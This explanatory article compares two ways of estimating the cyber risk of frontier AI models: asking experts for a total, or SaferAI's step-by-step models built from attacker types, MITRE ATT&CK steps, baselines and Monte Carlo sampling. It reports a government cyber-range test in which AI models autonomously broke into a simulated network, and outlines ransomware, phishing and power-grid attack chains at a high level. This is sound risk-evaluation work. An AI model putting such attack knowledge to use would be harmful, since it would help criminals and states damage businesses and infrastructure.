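# Estimating the cyber risk of frontier AI models: asking experts for the total or building it from step-by-step probabilities

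## Two ways to put a number on the cyber risk of an AI model

Estimating the cyber risk of a frontier AI model means working out how much damage attackers could do with its help. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They are good at reading and writing software, and the ability to find flaws in software is useful both for fixing them and for breaking in. Developers and government institutes therefore test new models for hacking ability. Converting the test results into an amount of harm, for instance in dollars a year, is a newer practice, and the people doing it disagree about the method. Some would ask cybersecurity experts to estimate the total directly. Others ask experts many small questions, each about one kind of attacker at one stage of an attack, and calculate the total from the answers.

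The developer of a new model needs an estimate of its total cyber risk to decide whether and how to release it. The developer can release the model to everyone, sell it only to vetted customers, add safeguards that block hacking requests, or hold it back. Every restriction has drawbacks, including for defenders who would have used the model to find holes in their own systems. Whether a restriction is justified depends on how much harm it prevents, which the developer has to estimate because there is no record of harm before release.

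### What a test result leaves open

The developer does have test results, and in late 2026 these can be startling. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on its hardest "cyber range" so far, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack rather than a single task. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into this network without human help in every completed run, although the institute had planted no route for them to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports success in 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI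 models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. The figure of $168 a break-in is not enough to estimate how much attackers with the same access would steal or destroy in a year. The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the simulated network and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But Help Net Security also reports that AISI thought bigger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the results, and that it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It is therefore unclear whether an estimate based on the test would be too high or too low. The test also did not measure how many criminals would try, which firms they would pick, or how much money a victim would lose.

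It is unclear what such test results imply about the overall risk from cyberattacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from this problem and notes that few published risk models explain how the cyber capabilities of AI might cause harm.

Most developers address the gap with capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of things a model might be able to do. Once a model can do one of them, the developer has to test further or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, found that capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold for cyber risk in its members' safety frameworks. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that can devise and execute new attack strategies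 against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI's result supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached this threshold, as the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

That is a serious finding, but it does not include an estimate of harm. A model can cross the threshold whether the world stands to lose $100 million or $100 billion from it. A model that fifty vetted banks can use and a model that anyone can download may both be "Critical", though the second would surely do far more damage. Good safeguards added by the developer also reduce the harm without changing the underlying capability.

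The Frontier Model Forum concedes much of this. It says the frameworks use words like "significant", "meaningful" and "material" without a settled meaning, and it lists the step from test performance to risk among the open questions. It also explains why companies still use capability thresholds. The alternative would be a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood or severity of the harm itself. That would measure the right thing, but future risk is so uncertain and complex to estimate that a developer could not apply the limit reliably. Anyone who proposes a method for estimating the harm is in effect claiming to overcome this problem.

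### The exchange between Fabien Roger and SaferAI

In 2026 SaferAI, a non-profit that develops quantitative risk management for AI, presented nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks on LessWrong, a forum many AI safety researchers read, and asked for criticism. Fabien Roger doubted that SaferAI was asking its experts the right question. Roger works on AI safety at Anthropic and was previously at Redwood Research, according to *Fabien Roger*, a profile from the AI safety mentoring programme MATS. The replies on SaferAI's behalf apparently came from Jakub Kryś, whom AI Safety Poland (2025) described as a research scientist at SaferAI with a doctorate in particle physics. The exchange almost certainly dates from spring 2026 or later, because it mentions Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that in April became the first to complete an earlier and easier AISI range.

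Roger and SaferAI disagree about which number to ask an expert for, not about whether to use numbers. In another forum post, Roger drew lessons from Douglas Hubbard's *The Failure of Risk Management*, which criticizes qualitative methods such as risk matrices and recommends quantitative ones.

SaferAI asks how likely threat actor X is to achieve technique Y on target Z, given access to a language model that can solve Cybench tasks up to difficulty D.

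- X is a level on a scale of attack operations from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from OC1, hobbyist hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states.
- Y is an attack step from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's goals (getting initial access, say), from techniques, which are ways to reach them (such as spear phishing, a deceptive message written for a chosen victim).
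- Z is a type of target, for example small companies.
- D is a place in a ranking of test tasks. Cybench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks on which every model earns a score. It has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a program or a file to recover a hidden string of text.

Once the blanks are filled in, an expert might have to estimate how likely a mid-level group (OC3) is to get into a small company's network by spear phishing if its AI model can solve a particular Cybench task and all the easier ones, but nothing harder. An answer of, say, 30% doesn't by itself show how much damage to expect. SaferAI multiplies many such probabilities together, then combines the result with the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the loss per successful attack. This calculation is a step-by-step model, and each quantity that goes into it is a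 risk factor. Murray et al. (2025) had already tested this format for having experts turn benchmark results into risk estimates in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, and judged the method promising but in need of improvement.

Roger would ask experts a much blunter question: given an AI model that is not yet in wide use, and a description of everything it can do, what do you think the median annual risk is? The expert estimates the total directly, and the organisers do no further modelling to reach the result. The wording was only a sketch in a comment, and "annual risk" could mean all the damage that cyberattacks do in a year or only the part that this AI model adds. A real survey would have to specify which, since the two could differ enormously.

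### Two choices, four combinations

The two questions differ in both their scope and the evidence about the model. The expert judges either a single attack step or the whole outcome. The evidence can be a benchmark score or everything known about the model, including cyber-range results, records of its behaviour and reports from early users. These choices are separate, so there are four ways to combine them.

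| | Evidence: a benchmark score | Evidence: all that is known of the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow question** (one actor, one technique, one target) | SaferAI's question | A variant that Roger considers and still ranks below the broad question |
| **Broad question** (yearly damage) | Neither side argued for it | Roger's proposal |

The top right cell matters most for understanding the disagreement. Roger guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than asking the narrow question, even if the narrow question came with a detailed description of the model. SaferAI therefore couldn't fully meet Roger's objection by adding such a description to the thin evidence from Cybench scores and leaving the rest of its method alone. Roger thought the case for asking directly was clearest when experts know much more about a model than its scores, and gave the example of Mythos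 Preview, whose benchmark results Roger thought were not very informative about its likely impact.

The two sides nearly agreed about the evidence. SaferAI granted in its reply that relying on just two benchmarks (the other is BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws) was probably the main limitation of its approach. Some of its experts had complained that the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the attack step they were supposed to judge. SaferAI said it was working on adding more risk indicators, such as cyber ranges and incident trackers. It uses the term for any measurable evidence about a model that can be used to infer a risk factor. The remaining dispute is mostly about how broad the experts' questions should be. SaferAI held that experts reason better about narrow questions, while Roger held that the hard part is estimating the total and that a fixed formula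 will miss things that strongly affect it.

The bottom left cell, where experts are denied information and asked for the total, would be useful in an experiment, though it looks pointless as a way of estimating risk. Suppose SaferAI's method gave $1 billion a year for some model and Roger's gave $5 billion. We could not tell whether the estimates differed because the question was broader or because the experts knew more. Putting all four versions to comparable groups of experts would separate the two effects. SaferAI said it would like to use both narrow and broad questions in future and check one against the other, but had so far lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

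Experts can also give a direct estimate without a formal survey. In a later comment, Roger distinguished formal elicitation on the big, difficult questions from narrow elicitation combined with a risk model, and then suggested a third option, which was to let one capable group, such as the model evaluator METR, do its best without any formal procedure. Roger claimed not to know the field well, but suspected that narrow questions plus a risk model would not improve much on this third option. Roger also favoured having experts explain their predictions, with explicit calculations if they liked, because that makes the predictions easier to audit. An expert who does this may well build a small step-by-step model on the way to a direct estimate but, unlike in the risk-model approach, can then overrule its result.

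How the organisers collect the answers is a separate matter. A common procedure is the Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's estimates and reasons, and then estimate again. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a large one, run by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative in late 2025 with 272 experts and three rounds. Its questions were very broad. The experts judged 24 categories of AI risk and thought 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, which could mean, among other things, a loss of over $100 billion. A developer could do little with these results when deciding whether to release a model, because the study put weapons and cyberattacks into one category and covered AI in general rather than any single model. That limitation comes from the questions rather than the procedure. SaferAI used a closely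 related procedure, with nine experts and two rounds, for its narrow questions.

### Baseline, uplift, median and mean

With either method, a developer needs to compare the experts' answer with a baseline, which is the estimated risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. Uplift is the change from that baseline when attackers use a model, and it can refer to a single risk factor or to the total risk. For example, if one type of attack would cost $2 billion a year without AI and $3 billion with it (both figures are invented), the uplift in total risk is $1 billion, or a factor of 1.5.

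The baseline in this sense describes a world without AI, not the present. SaferAI compiled its own largely from pre-2024 data, and attackers have had access to AI models since then. A developer deciding on a release in December 2026 would also want to know how much its model adds to the models attackers can already get, which may be much less than the uplift over a world without AI.

Roger asks for the median damage, which is the value that the damage is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The mean, or expected annual damage, is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two are close for most everyday quantities, but the mean is well above the median for cyber damage because a few very costly outcomes raise the mean without changing the median.

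Take an expert whose median is $1 billion a year and who is 90% sure that the damage will be between $0.1 billion and $10 billion. A convenient way to turn these figures into a full distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm, then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The upper end of a 90% interval lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, so σ = ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40. The mean is therefore $1 billion × exp(0.98), or about $2.7 billion. About 40% of the mean comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, those above $10 billion.

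A second expert might have the same median but be less sure, giving an interval from $0.01 billion to $100 billion. That doubles σ and raises the mean to about $50 billion. If asked only for the median, as in Roger's wording, the two experts would appear to agree, although their means differ by a factor of almost 19.

The mean is usually the better figure for a release decision. A release that promised benefits worth $2 billion a year would look worthwhile if compared with the first expert's median, but not if compared with the same expert's mean. Means can also be added across different kinds of attack, while medians in general cannot. For example, two independent risks like the first expert's have a combined median above $2 billion. SaferAI is inconsistent about which it uses, defining risk as the expected yearly impact but charting median damage. Comparing totals from the two methods makes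 sense only after checking that both are medians or both are means. If an expert gives a median without an interval, there isn't enough information to convert it to a mean.

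## How a total is built from actors, attack steps and targets

Each answer to SaferAI's narrow question gives one probability, for one actor at one attack step against one target. Two SaferAI papers from December 2025 explain how to combine many such answers into a figure in dollars a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The final calculation is simple, and most of the work and most of the room for error are in choosing which quantities to multiply and estimating them.

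For one kind of attack, the formula is

expected annual damage = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of actors who attempt this kind of attack, A is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage per success in dollars. P is itself a product, with one probability for each attack step.

SaferAI uses two factors for the number of attacks a year because AI could raise that number in two ways, and an expert would think about each differently. AI could draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, or it could let existing gangs work faster.

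As an invented example, suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year. To succeed, a gang has to get into the victim's network (initial access), run its own code there (execution), gain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation), spread to other machines (lateral movement) and finally do the damage, say by encrypting files (impact). Then the gangs get an AI model that helps with two of the five steps and saves them some time.

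| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 20 | 25 |
| Initial access | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Execution | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lateral movement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Impact | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.054 | 0.1008 |
| Successful attacks per year | 108 | 252 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
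| **Expected annual damage** | **$54 million** | **$126 million** |

The probability of initial access rises by a third, the probability of privilege escalation by 40% and the number of attempts by 25%. Together, these moderate increases multiply the damage by 2.3. That ratio doesn't depend on the factors that stay the same. If there were really 500 gangs, both totals would be five times as high, but the ratio would still be 2.3. A model like this can therefore be right about the relative uplift even if its dollar totals are badly wrong. However, a developer needs accurate dollar totals to weigh the harm of a release against its benefits.

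### Choosing the scenarios

Each combination of actor, target and "vector" (the kind of attack) needs its own model. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations, presumably from RAND's five actor levels, the 16 sectors on the US government's list of critical infrastructure, and seven kinds of attack. They could not model them all, so they favoured attacks that have been common and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also removed near-duplicates and any attack for which they expected AI to make little difference. They started from a published list of attack types, but it included entries such as phishing, which is only the beginning of an attack, so they worked with cybersecurity experts to describe whole attacks. Four experts helped them refine the scenarios over several rounds, and nine remained.

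| | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Small and mid-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the account details on a real invoice |
| 2 | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools and others with sensitive data | Entry with purchased passwords, data theft, extortion |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and mid-sized firms | Phishing emails that install password-stealing software, then sale of the passwords |
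| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails, sometimes for ransom |
| 5 | OC3 | Small businesses (75–250 employees) | Ransomware, entering through a flaw in a public web application |
| 6 | OC3 | Large businesses | The same |
| 7 | OC4 | A regional electricity utility | Moving from the office network into the control systems and cutting the power |
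| 8 | OC4 | A major electricity utility serving several states | The same |
| 9 | OC5 | A large defence and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

SaferAI paired scenario 5 with 6 and scenario 7 with 8 to see whether AI would let the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

SaferAI looked for scenarios where it expected AI to help, so the average uplift across the nine probably overstates the uplift for cybercrime as a whole. Its preference for historically common attacks has the opposite effect, because it leaves out attacks that only become possible with AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias and defend it, arguing that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

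The nine scenarios also don't add up to the world's cyber risk. Murray and colleagues say they often had to narrow a scenario before anyone could estimate it, and that covering much more of the risk would take many more risk models. Scenario 5, for example, covers only gangs of about ten people who attack firms of a certain size, get in through one kind of flaw, and both steal and encrypt the data. The developer from the previous section, who wants the total cyber risk of a new AI model, would still have to estimate it from these nine narrow totals, and SaferAI has no worked-out procedure for that.

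### Which attack steps count

To estimate P, SaferAI used the 14 tactics of MITRE ATT&CK. It decided against an attack tree, a diagram that traces every route through a typical victim's computer network, because no single network can represent all small businesses, data on specific network set-ups is scarce, and experts would have more questions than they could answer.

The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. In the small-business ransomware scenario, 11 of the 14 tactics are included. Murray and colleagues left out persistence, which means keeping access after a restart or a password change, because a fast gang can finish the attack without it. They left out defence evasion because the chance of getting caught already lowers the estimates for the other steps, and counting it again would make attacks look too hard. They also left out credential theft because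 it overlaps with privilege escalation.

SaferAI keeps the two preparatory tactics, reconnaissance and resource development, in the model and sets their probability to 100%. A gang that finds no victim or obtains no tools never launches an attack, so its failure lowers the number of attempts rather than the success rate. The quality of preparation also varies, and SaferAI counts it in the later steps. This makes the estimates quite demanding, because experts judging how much AI helps with initial access are supposed to remember that AI may also have helped the gang choose the victim and prepare the tools.

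SaferAI then splits a tactic into techniques only where AI might help with some techniques more than others. It doesn't split a tactic that nearly always succeeds, since this would add questions without changing the result much. It also avoids splitting when nobody knows which technique the attacker would use, which is often the case with state hackers. In the small-business scenario, it splits only the Impact tactic, into encrypting the files and extorting the payment, because a language model might help a gang negotiate even if it adds little to the encryption.

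When a tactic has several techniques, their probabilities combine in one of three ways. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one technique works 40% of the time and another 30%.

- **AND**: the attacker needs both. The probabilities multiply, p₁ × p₂, which gives 12%.
- **OR**: either is enough, and the attacker can try both. The attacker fails only if both fail, so the probability of success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), or equivalently p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. This gives 58%.
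- **CHOICE**: either is enough, but the attacker can try only one. A spy might smuggle data out in disguised network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, and trying both would risk exposure. The probability is then 40% or 30%, depending on the choice, or somewhere in between for a group of attackers who choose differently.

The OR rule in this form assumes that the techniques succeed or fail independently. It also covers only the routes on SaferAI's list. Modellers normally add a small "leak" term for routes that nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which, if anything, makes attacks look harder than they are.

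The tactics themselves combine by multiplication, since an attacker has to succeed at every one. Write sᵢ for success at step i, and read the vertical bar as "given that". The probability of a successful attack is then

P = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

This is true of any chain of events, whether or not they are independent. But nobody wants to answer a question that begins with a list of eight earlier successes, so SaferAI asks the experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded and that the attackers have an AI model at benchmark level B:

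P = ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

The simplification works if success at the previous step implies success at every step before it. An expert who forgets this may picture the average attacker rather than one who has already completed the earlier steps. Attackers who get that far tend to be more skilled or to have found a weaker victim, so the expert's probabilities, and therefore their product, would be too low.

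Two more simplifications make the questions answerable. Experts give one probability to cover every use of a tactic, although attackers often use the same tactic several times, for example to move from machine to machine. Each step also counts as either a success or a failure, even when a gang steals only half the data it wanted.

### Filling in the baseline

SaferAI next needs a baseline value for every factor. Murray and colleagues define the baseline as a situation in which any AI the attackers have cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. The figures come from government agencies, police cases, security companies and the trade press. The paper includes a full baseline for the small-business ransomware scenario, so readers can see how SaferAI arrived at each number.

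| Small-business ransomware, no AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Initial access | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Execution | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Discovery (finding the valuable systems) | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Lateral movement | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collection of data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
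| Command and control (staying in contact with the malware) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration (getting the data out) | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Impact (encryption) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed about 128 times a year. At roughly $0.8 million per success, the total cost would be about $102 million a year.

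SaferAI calculated the number of gangs by applying a series of fractions to an estimated 700 "affiliates", gangs that rent their ransomware from larger criminal operators. It assumed that about a third are groups of around ten people (rounded to 200), that 40% of those attack firms of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what is left get in by exploiting a software flaw, which leaves about ten gangs. Some of these fractions are much better supported than others. The 29% is from a large survey by the security company Sophos. For the share of gangs that both steal and encrypt data, SaferAI had sources with estimates of data theft ranging from 30% to 96% of ransomware cases, and it chose 40% because that figure was the easiest to use. Choosing 80% would have doubled both the number of gangs and the $102 million.

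The number of attempts was even harder to estimate, because criminals don't publish their failures. SaferAI made three estimates. The first, based on staff time, was that a ten-person gang could make about 150 attempts a year. The second worked back from the successes of known criminals and gave 350. The third assumed that a gang needs about one paid ransom a month to stay motivated, and gave 400. SaferAI settled on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the steps in the model imply 6.4%. At that rate, they would have been about 550 and 625, which would have made 200 look rather low.

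To estimate the damage, SaferAI assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment is $550,000, which makes an average of $165,000 per successful attack. It then added the cost of recovery. The 30% isn't among the steps that make up P because a victim who refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems. Recovery accounts for about four fifths of the damage in this scenario.

SaferAI also checked whether the result made sense. Its figures imply about $210,000 in ransom per gang member a year before costs. If all affiliates earned that much, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The two totals are encouragingly close, but the comparison doesn't cover recovery costs, and the assumption that all affiliates earn the same is generous.

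One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline, and SaferAI usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. In a small experiment, Murray and colleagues tested whether such a review catches mistakes. They gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified and supported with made-up reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. For execution, which they had raised from 50% to 85%, the reviewer suggested about 60%. The reviewer thought privilege escalation, raised from 70% to 90%, was a little high, and doubted that data collection, cut from 90% to 25%, would be much of an obstacle to the attackers.

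Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the process works. It does suggest that one expert can spot large errors, but SaferAI had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, which would make anyone more suspicious than usual. The reviewer also objected to the 90% so mildly that SaferAI would hardly have gone back to 70%. The experiment is little evidence of whether a reviewer would catch errors of 10 or 15 percentage points, and errors of that size in the same direction across nine steps would change P severalfold.

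### Attaching a benchmark to each factor

To estimate uplift, SaferAI has to use benchmark tasks to tell its experts how capable the attackers' AI model is. Murray and colleagues looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used another language model to grade answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench.

Murray and colleagues match each risk factor to one benchmark, either BountyBench or Cybench. In the small-business scenario, they use BountyBench for initial access, execution, privilege escalation, the number of actors and the number of attempts, mainly because its tasks involve breaking into real applications. They use Cybench for lateral movement, encryption, extortion, ransom size and recovery cost. They admit that some of these matches are strained. For example, they chose Cybench for ransom negotiations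 because it contains cryptography tasks, and better encryption might improve the gang's bargaining position. Using both benchmarks for every factor would have been more informative, but with five levels on each, an expert would have had to consider 25 combinations per factor instead of five.

Each level is an individual task. SaferAI ranks each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks five that span the range. For Cybench, difficulty is the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has no such measure, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and checked part of the result with an expert. An AI model is at the level of a task if it solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at harder ones.

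Real AI models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of in late 2025 came from a model that had found the flaw in five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 by difficulty. To convert this result into a level, SaferAI added up the ranks, which gives 113, and worked out how many tasks, counting up from the easiest, would fit within that sum. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the model as able to solve those 14 tasks and no others. This convention is workable, but the real model had failed at 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three much harder ones.

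SaferAI seems to have made a mistake in the next step. The human experts had judged only five of the tasks, so SaferAI looked for the hardest of the five that was no harder than task 14. It chose one that it places 13th in the text but 16th in its ranking. If 16th is correct, the model should have been placed a level lower, at task 3, and the human experts' estimate for late-2025 AI is based on too capable a model.

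### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its main study, and nine agreed to take part. All nine worked on the small-business ransomware scenario. SaferAI gave them the baseline, descriptions of the benchmark tasks and background material on past attacks. It asked them to assume that the attackers had unrestricted access to the AI model, with no working safeguards. It also encouraged them to consider what else a model could do if it could solve a given task, not just the skills the task required.

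For each factor at each level, an expert answered four questions, in an order meant to reduce overconfidence:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The last question matters because people mean different things by "plausible". One expert may give a range that is almost certain to contain the true value, and another may give one that contains it two times out of three. Asking experts how confident they are in their ranges lets SaferAI treat the two differently.

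The experts first answered alone and wrote down their reasons. They then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, who focused on the points of disagreement. On the number of actors, for example, some experts argued that AI would not help with the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation because that barrier is not technical. The LockBit group, for instance, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new gangs might skip affiliation and use old ransomware code that anyone can find. After the discussion, the experts answered all the questions again, alone and without having to agree, and SaferAI used these second answers. This procedure is a variant of the Delphi study known as the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

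Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels, which made 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a reason. SaferAI did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, reasoning that they have little room to improve. In the small-business scenario, this excluded discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. Raising any one of these to 100% would increase the total by less than 18%. But their four baseline probabilities multiply to about 59%, so if a very capable AI model made all four steps certain, there would be about 1.7 times as many successful attacks, and SaferAI's model would not include that increase.

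Even so, estimating this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. SaferAI could not afford to do the same for the other eight, so it used simulated experts for them. These were five instances of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to answer as a particular kind of specialist, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. The prompt has the model analyse the benchmark task and what an AI that could solve it would be able to do, then set a plausible range, make an estimate and criticise it. Further rounds did not noticeably improve the answers, so SaferAI used only one. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones. Eight of the nine totals therefore combine a baseline based on human judgement with an uplift estimated by a language model.

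### From the answers to a distribution

Multiplying the best guesses would give a single number, as in the $102 million above. SaferAI wants a range that reflects how unsure the experts are, so it turns every answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, a flexible curve that always stays between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of actors have no natural upper limit, and for these it uses the PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with its peak at the most likely value m. Its mean is

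μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

SaferAI takes m from the expert's best guess, then uses a computer to search for the a and b that best fit the expert's range and confidence. If the expert was 80% sure that the value fell within a range, about 80% of the distribution should lie inside it.

The formula shows why multiplying best guesses can mislead. The baseline for the number of gangs was 10, with a range from 1 to 40. Using the ends of that range as a and b gives a rough mean of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6, or 13.5. This is 35% above the best guess because the range extends much further upwards than downwards. Doing the same for every factor in the small-business table and multiplying the means raises the total from $102 million to about $160 million, even though the underlying estimates are the same.

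SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity is a node with arrows running to it from the quantities it depends on. The network starts with the two benchmark levels. Arrows lead from them to the attack steps, the number of actors, the attempts and the damage, and from those to the total. Choosing a benchmark level selects the experts' answers for that level throughout the network. A user who is unsure how capable a model is can instead spread the probability over several levels.

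The total then comes from Monte Carlo sampling, which means calculating it many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each draw goes as follows:

1. Fix the benchmark levels, or draw them if they are uncertain.
2. Pick one of the experts at random, each with the same chance.
3. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
4. Combine the values into a total and record it.

Murray and colleagues used 100,000 draws for the simulated experts' version of the small-business scenario. The recorded totals form a distribution, which gives a mean, a median and the chance of exceeding a given amount.

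All the values in a draw come from the same expert, rather than a new one for each factor, because an expert's answers tend to be correlated. Someone who thinks AI will transform hacking will probably give high values for both the number of actors and the success rate. Suppose one expert expects 10 actors with a 10% chance of success, another expects 40 actors with a 40% chance, and each actor makes one attempt. Keeping each expert's answers together gives either 1 success or 16, for an average of 8.5. Mixing them gives 1, 4, 4 or 16, for an average of 6.25. Half of the mixed results combine one expert's number of actors with the other's success rate, a combination neither expert expects, and mixing also makes the extreme outcomes look rarer than the experts believe. SaferAI's sampling preserves the disagreement between experts, but it draws each factor independently within one expert's answers.

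The resulting range describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. If 5% of the draws exceed $1 billion, SaferAI's experts collectively put a 5% chance on the *expected* annual damage being that high. This doesn't mean that one year in 20 will bring a billion-dollar loss. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert's estimate of the average damage of an attack should include the small chance of an enormous loss, but that this is hard to do by intuition. They therefore think their method probably underestimates the total wherever such losses matter. They recommend modelling these losses separately, but have not yet done so for any of the nine scenarios.

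## What the step-by-step models found and why their authors defend them

SaferAI ran each of its nine models at three levels of AI capability. The lowest was the baseline. At the middle level, attackers had the best AI models of late 2025, without safeguards. At the highest, they had a hypothetical AI model that could reliably solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench. Murray and colleagues then divided the mean expected damage with AI by the mean at baseline.

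In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI, and it was generally a good deal higher still with AI that saturated the benchmarks. Late-2025 AI made the biggest difference to the simplest attack, in which hobbyists use phishing to change the account details on a real invoice. The simulated experts thought AI models could already write personalised emails and research the victims. They expected late-2025 AI to help less with the attack on a major electricity utility, because it could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but they thought a model that saturated the benchmarks probably could. The results showed no clear pattern across actor levels, so they don't support the common idea that AI mainly helps amateurs, or that it mainly helps states.

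The best BountyBench result SaferAI used in its study was 12.5%, far from saturation. AI has improved so much since then that a developer deciding on a release in December 2026 should probably give more weight to the saturated results than to the late-2025 ones.

Murray and colleagues also split the uplift into "efficacy uplift", the increase in the probability that an attack succeeds, and "volume uplift", the increase in the number of attacks. In the invented example from the previous section, efficacy rose by a factor of 1.87 and volume by 1.25, which together give the 2.3-fold increase in damage. In SaferAI's results, late-2025 AI improved the success rate in every scenario except data theft with purchased passwords and state espionage. The total for the password scenario still rose because it had one of the largest increases in volume.

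The paired scenarios did not clearly show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger victims. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small businesses but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. In the electricity scenarios, large utilities had a bigger rise in attackers than small ones but a smaller rise in successful attacks.

### The two scenarios in which AI lowered the risk

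Expected damage fell below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware against large businesses. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. First, the simulated experts often argued that late-2025 AI would hinder the attackers, for example by misleading them. The experts applied this argument to the whole espionage operation and, in the ransomware scenario, to the size of the ransom. Second, their ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

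The ranges can lower an estimate even when the best guess rises. In the small-business scenario, the baseline number of gangs had a best guess of 10, but its wide range put the mean at about 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the number slightly and answers 11, with a range from 8 to 14. The mean is then (8 + 4 × 11 + 14)/6 = 11, which is 19% below the baseline mean even though the best guess is 10% higher. If the same thing happened to the number of attempts and the damage per attack, the total would fall by almost half, although the expert expected every factor to rise.

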